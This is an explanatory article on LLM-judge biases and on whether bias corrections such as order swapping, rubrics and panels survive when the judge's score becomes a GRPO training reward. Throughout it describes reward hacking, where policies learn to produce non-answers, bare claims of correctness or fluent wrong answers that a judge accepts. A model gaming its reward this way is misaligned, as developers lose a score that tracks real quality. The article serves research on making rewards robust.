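# Do corrections for LLM judge bias survive when the judge becomes a reinforcement learning reward?

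## Judges, their biases and how a score becomes a reward

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares answers, usually ones that other language models wrote. Developers use judges when a simple program can't do the grading. For example, a program can check a sum by matching it against the correct answer, but it can't check whether an explanation of inflation is clear that way. People can assess clarity, but they are slow and must be paid, while a judge takes seconds. Developers first used judges to rank chatbots. They now also use them to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model produces answers and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

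LLM judges make systematic mistakes, and researchers have found ways to reduce them by changing how they prompt the judge. This doesn't show that the fixes still work once a model trains against the judge.

The standard reference for using LLMs as judges is *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions, collected answers from six models, and compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of human experts. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. The paper also began the list of judge biases that later work has extended.

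An LLM judge can evaluate answers in two basic ways. In single-answer scoring, it receives a question and one answer and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Comparison can pick up small differences that scores miss, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers, and eight answers make 28 pairs. Scoring needs only one judgment per answer, but it is coarser, and two answers often get the same number. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reduced those ties by averaging over all possible scores, each weighted by the probability the judge gave it. The average beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons.

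### The known biases

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between error and bias in a judge's verdicts in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. A judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error, because it misjudged the quality of the answer. A judge is biased when its verdict changes with something irrelevant to the task while the quality of the answer stays the same, for instance when adding the word "undoubtedly" makes a false claim about decimals more acceptable to the judge.

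Order bias is the best-known bias in LLM judges. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question and showed every pair to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%, and all three tended to favour the first answer. The test was hard, as even people could not always tell the answers apart. Newer judges show much less order bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for five LLM judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024.

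Some judges still have position bias, though. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far each of 21 judges strayed from picking the first answer half the time. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small, cheap model of the kind that is tempting for training runs with many judge calls. Qwen 3 8B also had a test-retest reliability of at least 0.95, so checking its repeatability would not have revealed the bias.

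Some LLM judges still favour longer answers, but this is no longer a general rule. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by restating their list items in new words. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. The direction of the bias now depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured it on a scale from −1 (always prefers the shorter answer) to +1 (always prefers the longer) and reported +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. All five of the 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested penalised padding, which is also a bias when the padded answer is the better one.

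Style bias, by contrast, is large in most of the judges Soumik tested. Given the same content in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) and in plain prose, all five judges favoured markdown, by 0.10 for GPT-4o and up to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on a subsample of only 30 pairs, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

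In a second test, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave wrong answers professional formatting and left right answers plain. Claude Opus 4.6 still picked the right answer 98% of the time, and the weakest of the three judges did so 91% of the time. The two results are consistent if formatting mainly decides between equally good answers and rarely makes a judge choose an answer it can recognise as wrong. In that case, the high accuracy would be less reassuring for training, where the judge often has to separate several similar answers from the same model.

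A confident tone misleads current judges less than its reputation suggests. When Yin and colleagues phrased wrong answers assertively and right ones hesitantly, Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 99% of the time and the other two judges about 92% to 93%. When they attached invented studies and institutions to the wrong answers, accuracy fell to 79% for Claude Opus 4.6 and to 51%, close to chance, for Gemma 4 26B. Both tests drew on the same set of questions, so question difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Lukassen and colleagues found that an invented citation on the better answer turned judges against it, so authority bias may not have a consistent direction.

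The last main bias is self-preference. Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but they could not show that this was bias rather than chance in a small sample. A model may also prefer its own answers because they are good. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior answer from another model.

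In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured something close to this on programming tasks, where unit tests show whether code is correct. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failures at about 20 times the rate for unrelated models' failures. The ratio is large partly because GPT-5 made few mistakes (its verdicts were 97% accurate), and for most other judges it was between 1 and 2. Still, a developer who picks a judge from the same family as the model in training risks building this bias into the reward.

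### Five corrections

A grading-time correction changes how one asks the judge, or how one combines its scores, without retraining it. Five are in common use.

Order swapping targets order bias. The judge sees each pair of answers twice, once in each order, and an answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times; otherwise the result is a tie. A variant averages the scores from the two orders.

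Giving a judge a reference answer can keep it from being misled by the answer it is grading. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted wrong solutions to maths problems that it could solve when asked separately. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem first and added its solution to the grading prompt, its grading failures fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20.

A rubric replaces one overall impression with a list of criteria, which the judge scores separately or together. It is meant to fix vague and shifting standards. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges apply different criteria to different answers to the same question. Practitioners also recommend rubrics to keep judges from favoring a confident tone, as *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) does.

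Calibration maps scores to new values so that answers scored 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. It is meant for overconfident judges. Lukassen and colleagues measured one such model, Solar Decide, which returns probabilities instead of text. On one set of answers, its average confidence was 90%, but it was right in 67% of cases.

A panel has several judges assess the same answer, then averages their verdicts, takes a vote or requires agreement. The idea is that judges from different model families will not share the same biases, especially self-preference. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) traces the approach to 2024 work by Verga and colleagues.

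Researchers validated these corrections on fixed sets of answers. Soumik, for example, tested nine strategies, including swapping, a rubric and repeated votes, on five judges. He used 400 pairs of answers with human votes, 200 pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal, and 375 pairs of his own. Some of these answers are deliberately misleading, but none changed in response to the judges' scores.

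### From a score to a reward

In training, the answers do change. The model being trained is the policy, and one answer sampled from it during training is a rollout. A widely used training method is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, which the developers of DeepSeekMath introduced in 2024. With a judge as the source of reward, one round goes like this:

1. The policy writes a group of rollouts for the same prompt, eight for example.
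2. The judge scores each rollout, and the score becomes its reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the rollout's advantage.
5. It updates the policy so that the words of rollouts with positive advantage become more likely and those of rollouts with negative advantage less likely.

Written out, the advantage of rollout *i* is

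*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

where *r*ᵢ is its reward. Two brakes usually apply in the last step. One limits how much a single update can gain from changing the probability of any word, and the other penalises the policy for drifting far from a reference model. Then the changed policy writes new rollouts and the cycle repeats.

A rollout's advantage depends only on how its reward compares with the others in its group. If a judge scores every answer two points too high, this does no damage, because subtracting the group mean removes the excess. But the same error does a lot of damage if it affects only answers with headings and the group contains rollouts both with and without them. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

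Suppose the judge accepts or rejects each rollout, giving a reward of 1 or 0. If it accepts one of eight, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354, so the accepted rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.354, or about 2.5. If it accepts six, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.463, so each accepted rollout has an advantage of only about 0.54.

| Accepted, of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
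|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.354 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.535 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.750 | 0.463 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.354 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

These figures divide the squared deviations by seven, one less than the group size. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the full eight, which gives 2.65 and 0.58 for the same two cases. Either way, a rare accepted answer on a hard prompt gets more than four times the push of a routine one on an easy prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method itself, since dividing by a small standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

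Accepted answers are also most likely to be wrong on hard prompts. Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the policy gets a prompt right 75% of the time, fewer than 2% of accepted answers are wrong. If it gets a prompt right 2% of the time, about 71% are wrong. The judge's error rates are the same on both prompts, but on the second, the strongest reinforcement in the whole procedure goes mostly to wrong answers.

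Reward hacking occurs when the reward rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. It requires no intent. Some rollouts happen to contain a feature the judge overrates, so they score above their group's mean, and the update makes the feature more common. Style can also drift for reasons other than the judge. *OR Else* (2026) cites work showing that standard GRPO has an optimization bias that can favour longer answers, so growing length during training is weak evidence of a length-biased judge.

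Biases too weak to change a verdict can still affect the reward. Lukassen and colleagues studied models that return a probability for each answer, and found that several irrelevant cues moved the probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of prompts without changing the verdict. These shifts change a reward based on the probability, even though a benchmark that counts changed verdicts misses them. GRPO also magnifies small differences when the rewards in a group are close together.

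As training changes the policy, an off-the-shelf judge also has to score answers that are less and less like the benchmark answers it was tested on. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the same shift for reward models, which are models trained to output a score. The policy's text moves further and further from the examples the reward model learned from.

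Suppose the judge always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, which makes up one in a thousand of the policy's answers at the start of training. A random sample of 500 of the policy's answers, the size Yin and colleagues used to test each bias, has a 61% chance of containing none. A training run with 1,000 prompts and eight rollouts each will produce about eight on the first pass and reward them, which makes them more frequent on the second. Because training reinforces the answers the judge overrates, a correction that passed the fixed test may still fail during training.

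## What it means for a correction to survive training

A correction is durable if the gap between the judge's score and the gold check stays within a set limit while the policy keeps optimizing against the corrected judge. For a judge that accepts or rejects each answer, the gap at training step *t* is

gap(*t*) = share of answers the judge accepts − share of answers that are right

Both shares are computed on the same answers, freshly sampled from the policy at that step. Two shares can't differ by more than 1, so every correction meets a loose enough limit. The definition is useful only if the developer picks a small limit before training, such as a rise of 0.05 over the starting gap, and states which policy, prompts and number of steps it applies to.

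Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tracks this gap and splits it into the judge's two kinds of mistake:

gap = (1 − *a*) × FPR − *a* × FNR

Here *a* is the policy's accuracy, FPR is the false-positive rate, and FNR is the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter model answer grade-school maths problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, judge its own answers without a reference answer, and train on the verdicts. At the start, the model got 20.9% of problems right. As a judge, it accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of right ones, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.51. After training, the gap was 0.74. The judge was already bad before training, but it counts as not durable because the gap grew by 0.23 during training.

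Under the formula, the gap also can't exceed 1 − *a*. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the gap is at most 0.10, however poor the judge is. Almost any correction can therefore look durable when the training prompts are easy.

A fair test requires training a policy against the corrected judge. Rescoring answers from a policy trained against the uncorrected judge takes less compute, but it only shows whether the correction catches the exploits that policy already learned. Training never rewarded that policy for answers that get past the corrected judge.

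Durability is a weaker requirement than some formal definitions set. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if increasing it can never decrease the true reward. No real judge will meet that standard, because over all possible policies only a proxy equivalent to the true reward is unhackable, apart from trivial cases in which one of the two is constant.

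*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a more realistic assumption, that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. This definition describes a collapse well, but it doesn't cover a policy whose accuracy stays flat while the judge's acceptance rate climbs, since that policy is no worse than before. Under durability, this is still a failure, because the score has stopped tracking quality.

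### Accuracy, average bias and human agreement

The measurements that developers usually report for a judge are all taken on fixed answers, and none of them guarantees durability.

A judge's accuracy on fixed answers, the most obvious measure of a correction, can improve even when the judge then fails as a reward. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small judge that compares maths answers with a reference. On fixed answers, its precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of right answers it accepts) from 0.49 to 0.62. They then used it as part of the reward in GRPO. After about 450 steps, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers because the policy had found meaningless strings that the judge accepted despite having the reference. The policy's accuracy later collapsed.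 The less accurate original judge showed no such gap in training.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar result in creative writing in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained some judges to reason before giving a verdict and others to answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the judges that answered at once produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. With 4B judges and a 4B policy, the policy trained on the reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803, compared with 961 for the policy trained on the other judge, and had fallen to 501 by step 460. The ratings came from a larger judge trained on Reddit votes, not from human readers, and a follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

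An inaccurate reward can also be durable. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write code, rewarding some for passing a benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and others for passing roughly a hundred extra tests. Many wrong programs passed the original tests, which inflated the reward by 8.4 points. But this inflation was present from the first steps and didn't grow over 400 steps, and the two groups ended 0.2 points apart on held-out tasks. The study used unit tests rather than an LLM judge, but the definition applies to both.

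Low average bias can be misleading because false accepts and false rejects cancel out. Suppose half the answers are right, and the judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy is then zero. Training makes wrongly accepted answers more common and wrongly rejected ones rarer, and both changes widen the gap. If the judge ends up accepting 60% of wrong answers and rejecting no right ones, the gap is 0.30, even though accuracy hasn't changed.

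In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) produced both changes by adding errors to a perfect arithmetic checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy stopped using that format, and learning was only delayed. When the checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word, the effect depended on the word. A polite opening word left the policy stuck below its normal accuracy. The name of a programming language led the policy to write code with made-up output instead of calculating, and its accuracy fell to near zero, even though the checker's false-positive rate had been very low at the start.

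Errors unrelated to the content of an answer are much less harmful. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped verdicts on code at random. When 5% of wrong programs were accepted and 5% of right ones rejected, the best unit-test score during training was 0.892. Raising both rates to 30% lowered it only to 0.869. So a judge that errs at random on 30% of answers can be a safer reward than one that almost never errs at first but makes errors the policy can learn to exploit. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) also conclude from 58 studies that whether the policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

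Agreement with human preferences has the same weakness. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges whose scores on three preference benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. Each judge supplied the reward for training the same 8B policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving on outside tests, while the other collapsed. On one benchmark, the judge whose policy collapsed gave an unsound reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for the other judge. This difference may explain the collapse. For example, a judge that prefers the kinder answer because it has bullet points agrees with people until a policy starts adding bullet points to everything. The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of only two judges doesn't demonstrate it.

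### Quality that peaks and quality that never rises

The best-known measurement of a reward going wrong comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so a large reward model played the part of the human. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimized policies against those, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-N, the gold score followed

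*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the formula has β log *d* in place of β*d*.

Training against an LLM judge can produce a different curve, in which quality never rises. In Zhou's experiment, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found the same pattern when training with GRPO in 12 pairings of a small policy with a judge. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang logged it, and no pairing gained more than 0.04 in average accuracy on held-out problems. In one pairing, acceptance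 rose from 0.57 to 0.91 while accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.25.

Wang also trained both policies on the gold check. The larger policy gained 0.054 in accuracy, so the judges caused its lack of progress when it was trained on their scores. The smaller policy made no detectable gain even with the gold check, so its lack of progress under the judges is weaker evidence against them.

Wang reports that the policy exploited wrong answers that the judge accepted, starting from the first step, and distinguishes this from overoptimization in the sense of Gao and colleagues, where the proxy helps before it hurts. If quality peaks, a developer can preserve the gain by stopping early, and Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for drifting from the starting policy had much the same effect. If quality never rises, there is no good checkpoint to go back to, and the developer has to change the reward itself.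 The judge's score looks the same in both cases as it does during real progress, so a gold check is necessary to tell them apart.

### Exposure

A judge may have dozens of flaws, and a policy usually exploits only one or two of them. A flaw affects training only when the policy writes an answer that triggers it and the judge then accepts that answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

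exposure = share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern × the judge's false-positive rate on it

The expected number of times training rewards a pattern per step is the number of answers in the step, times the share of answers that contain the pattern, times the share of those that the judge accepts. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about three times per step. A pattern that appears in only 0.1% of answers is rewarded about once every four steps, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

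Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts what a policy will exploit, using 14 families of known exploits. All were non-answers, such as stray symbols, gibberish, a bare assertion that the answer is correct, or the opening of a solution with nothing after it. The judges saw a reference answer and were accurate on ordinary answers. The six they measured scored between 93% and 99%, with right and wrong answers weighted equally.

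The policy, a 1.5B model, almost never wrote such things unprompted. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers fell into any of the families, so the researchers planted the patterns. Before each run, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with each pattern. They rotated these doses across three starting policies so that every pattern received every dose once. This separated how often the policy wrote a pattern from how readily a judge accepted it, which might otherwise be correlated.

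They then ran GRPO 36 times, for 300 steps each:

- 24 runs combined four judges with two sets of problems and the three starting policies. The policy had originally solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times.
- 9 runs used three further judges, on hard problems only, to see whether the predictions carried over.
- 3 runs used policies without planted patterns, as a control.

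A pattern counted as exploited when the share of wrong answers that showed it and got past the judge had risen by at least five percentage points on two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all of them the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure.

| Measure taken before training | Runs in which the first exploited pattern ranked highest, of 12 | Separation of exploited from unexploited patterns (0.5 = chance) |
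|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0.937 |
| Frequency in the policy's answers alone | 2 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | cannot rank patterns | 0.379 |

The last column gives the chance, across the 24 runs with the four main judges, that an exploited pattern ranks above an unexploited one. The figure for accuracy is calculated on the assumption that less accurate judges are more exploitable. It is below 0.5, so the assumption was wrong for these judges.

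The false-positive rate alone does well in the last column because many patterns had a rate near zero and were not exploitable. It does much worse at identifying the winner among the exploitable patterns. In 5 of the 12 runs, the winner had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

Exposure also predicted the timing. No pattern that started below 1.92 expected rewards per step was exploited first, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to exploitation. The fitted line gives about 138 steps for an exposure of two rewards per step and about 68 for four. Six further runs planted only two patterns each, making up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. In each pair, one pattern had the higher exposure, while the other was higher on one of the two factors that determine exposure. The pattern with the higher exposure was exploited first in all six runs, within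 the range of steps that Lyu and colleagues had recorded in advance.

The study also helps explain Huang and colleagues' result. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies against both of their judges. On hard problems, all three policies exploited the fine-tuned judge and only one exploited the original, although the fine-tuned judge was more accurate. Fine-tuning had raised the false-positive rate on one kind of non-answer from 13% to 63%, an increase that a test on ordinary answers doesn't reveal.

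### Why only hard prompts

All 12 cases of exploitation occurred on hard problems. On easy problems, patterns with exposures of up to 9.4 rewards per step did not lead to exploitation.

GRPO's group normalization accounts for much of this. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems but only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, so GRPO reinforced the same exploit about 2.6 times as strongly on hard problems.

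There is a second effect. A pattern gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other answers. If the judge accepts 65% of ordinary answers, a trick that works 60% of the time loses on average. Lyu and colleagues put this into a refined score, in which *q* is the share of the starting policy's answers that the judge accepts:

frequency × (FPR − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

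This improved the separation from 0.974 to 0.993, mostly by lowering the ranks of the patterns that never became common on easy problems. Egashira and colleagues had found a similar product in their experiments with trigger words, where the damage depended on how often the policy initially used the word and how much advantage the word brought.

### What happens when one flaw is blocked

Four more runs come closest to testing a correction. In these, Lyu and colleagues repeated earlier runs but added a rule that rejected one pattern regardless of the judge's verdict.

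In two runs, the researchers blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy still exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited before, and another took its place, 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. In the run where exposure predicted the wrong pattern, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time but also accepted 26% of the policy's answers overall, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

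A correction that lowers a judge's average error may therefore leave the flaw that the policy learns to exploit. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts pattern A 60% of the time and pattern B 90% of the time, and the policy writes A in 2% of its answers and B in 0.1%. A new grading prompt stops the judge from accepting B. The average false-positive rate over the two patterns drops from 75% to 30%, which would be an excellent result in a paper on judge robustness. But the judge still accepts A 60% of the time, and the policy was going to exploit A first because it writes A much more often.

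Exposure also depends on the policy, which correcting the judge doesn't change. The same correction can survive training with one policy and fail with another that more often writes the kind of answer the judge misgrades. A developer therefore has to measure the judge's mistakes on answers sampled from the actual starting policy and training prompts. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 samples for each combination of policy and problem set, about 5% of the answers in one training run.

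Even then, the prediction covers only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern later overtook the first one to spread, although its starting exposure had been only 0.89 to 1.46 rewards per step. It did so because the judge accepted it at a higher rate. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, and only a pattern with a higher rate can gain. A rare flaw that the judge almost always accepts can therefore matter late in a long run even if it was harmless at the start.

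These experiments used one 1.5B policy, problems with whole-number answers and 14 kinds of exploit that researchers already knew. The list did not include fluent wrong answers like those Zhou's and Wang's policies produced. A larger policy may find other exploits outside the list, and researchers can't compute the exposure of a pattern they haven't thought of. The biggest departure from practice was planting the exploits. Planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, and none of the three control runs showed any exploitation within 300 steps. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three policies, so they are not fully independent.

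Zhang's experiment suggests that high exposure doesn't reliably predict damage. Zhang also audited the reward before training, by sampling programs from the untrained model and counting the wrong ones that passed. The audit predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but those programs didn't become more common. One likely reason is that each mistake was specific to one task. An empty assertion of correctness, by contrast, works on every prompt, so rewarding it on one problem makes it more likely on all the others.

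## Biases the policy can control and biases it cannot

Headings and the order of the answers both sway LLM judges. A policy can learn to add headings, but it can't control the order because the developer's code sets it. A correction for order can therefore be much safer in training than a correction for style, as long as the two effects are separate.

### The answer and its presentation

Write the judge's score as a function of three things:

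*s* = *J*(*x*, *y*, *z*)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, and *z* is the presentation, meaning everything else in front of the judge that the evaluator decides. It includes which of two answers comes first, the order of the criteria in a rubric, and the wording of the grading instructions. The evaluator must set *z* without looking at *y*. The score then splits into three parts:

*J*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *q*(*x*, *y*) + *b*(*x*, *y*) + *e*(*x*, *y*, *z*)

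The first part, *q*, is the quality of the answer. The second, *b*, is the judge's error on that answer, averaged over all the presentations the evaluator might use. The third, *e*, is the difference between the error under one presentation and that average, so it averages to zero across presentations. A policy-controllable bias is one that depends on the answer, so *b* includes errors caused by length, headings, a confident tone and invented citations. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar equation, with random noise in place of *e*.

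If the evaluator draws *z* at random for each judgment, *e* adds nothing to the expected reward of any answer, so the policy can't learn to exploit it. If the evaluator always uses the same presentation, *e* becomes a function of the prompt and the answer. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes any part of *e* that is equal for all answers, but the policy can exploit the rest just as it can exploit a judge's preference for headings. The policy is therefore unable to exploit an order effect only if the evaluator varies the order or averages over it.

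### What order swapping guarantees

Let *f*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the judge picks the first answer it reads when *a* comes first and *b* second. The averaging variant of order swapping gives *a* this reward:

*r*(*a*, *b*) = ½ [*f*(*a*, *b*) + 1 − *f*(*b*, *a*)]

The reward of *b* against *a* is the same expression with the letters exchanged. When the two are added, all the *f* terms cancel:

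*r*(*a*, *b*) + *r*(*b*, *a*) = 1

If the judge's scores are averaged over both orders of the two answers, neither answer gains from its position. Two identical answers therefore get exactly 0.5, as Xu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF*. They used this average as the reward when training a 70-billion-parameter model at ByteDance.

The derivation assumes nothing about the judge. It may favour the first answer slightly on essays and heavily on code, and the terms still cancel. They also cancel for pairs that no benchmark contains, including whatever odd text a policy produces after a thousand training steps. This is why swapping is durable for what it targets. (If the judge returns a verdict instead of a probability, the equation holds on average over repeated calls.)

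Developers can also train the judge to ignore order. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) does this, and Pan and colleagues describe work that rewards a judge both for being correct and for giving the same verdict in both orders. Xu, Zuo and colleagues put both orders of every pair in the same training batch and added a small penalty for disagreement between them. This training improves the judge, but the judge learns to ignore order from examples and may fail to do so on answers unlike those examples, which policy training produces. Xu, Zuo and colleagues still averaged both orders when they computed the reward, which seems right.

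### What swapping leaves

Swapping does nothing about the judge's other preferences. We can measure each influence on the judge in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that it picks an answer, and influences add up on this scale. A total of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means 73% and 2 means 88%. If the judge gives the first answer a bonus of 1, a rollout facing an opponent of equal quality wins 73% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, for an average of 50%. If the rollout also has a stylistic feature worth 1, it wins 88% of the time in first position and 50% in second, for an average of 69%.

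| Rollout compared with its opponent | Order effect | Wins when first | Wins when second | Swapped average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Equal quality, style worth 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Equal quality, style worth 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Worse by 0.5, style worth 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Worse by 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Worse by 2 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

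A rollout with the feature still wins, even if it is somewhat worse than its opponent. It would also get 0.69 if it were better by 1 and had no special style, so the two cases cannot be distinguished from the reward.

The training results of Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, suggest that this happens in practice. Their system, Rubric-ARM, uses one 8B model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to compare two answers using it. They trained a 7B policy with GRPO, averaging every reward over both answer orders. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares answers with those of a reference model, the policy's score rose from 33.5 to 56.2. On the version that corrects for answer length, it rose only from 36.2 to 44.8, so the correction removed more than half of the apparent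 gain. The order-averaged reward may have favoured longer answers, although GRPO's own tendency to lengthen them could also have contributed.

### How large order effects still are

Xu, Liu and colleagues also measured how much answer order affects the accuracy of several trained judges. They tested each judge with the answers in the dataset's original order, with every pair flipped, and with pairs flipped at random. On one instruction-following benchmark, RRM-7B was right on 29.6% of pairs in one fixed order and 75.8% in the other. With random flips it scored 51.0%, about chance, so a developer who had tested only the favourable order would have overestimated its accuracy.

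| Judge | Gap between the highest and lowest accuracy across the three settings, average over six benchmarks (points) |
|---|---|
| RRM-7B | 22.1 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 6.2 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 4.6 |
| Rubric-RM | 2.5 |
| Rubric-ARM | 1.3 |

The Rubric-ARM paper attributes the judge's stability to shuffling the answers during training. Its comparison of judges doesn't isolate the effect of shuffling, because the judges also differ in other ways. Rubric-RM, an earlier rubric-based judge, was already fairly stable.

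Off-the-shelf judges vary just as much. For comparisons of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates an order effect of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where a negative number means a preference for the later answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict changed with the order on 908 pairs. It chose the later answer both times in 794 of them and the earlier answer both times in one. It is therefore not safe to assume that an untested judge has order effects as small as those Lukassen and colleagues found in five judges from 2026.

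Swapping removes the unfairness of a strong order effect but doesn't restore the lost information. If the −2.35 is in log-odds, an answer that deserves a lead of 1 gets a swapped average of 0.59, compared with 0.73 from a judge without order bias. GRPO partly makes up for this when the reward is a probability, because it rescales the differences within a group. It can't when the judge returns only verdicts. If the judge always picks the later answer, every rollout gets a swapped reward of 0.5, so the correction survives training but leaves the policy nothing to learn from.

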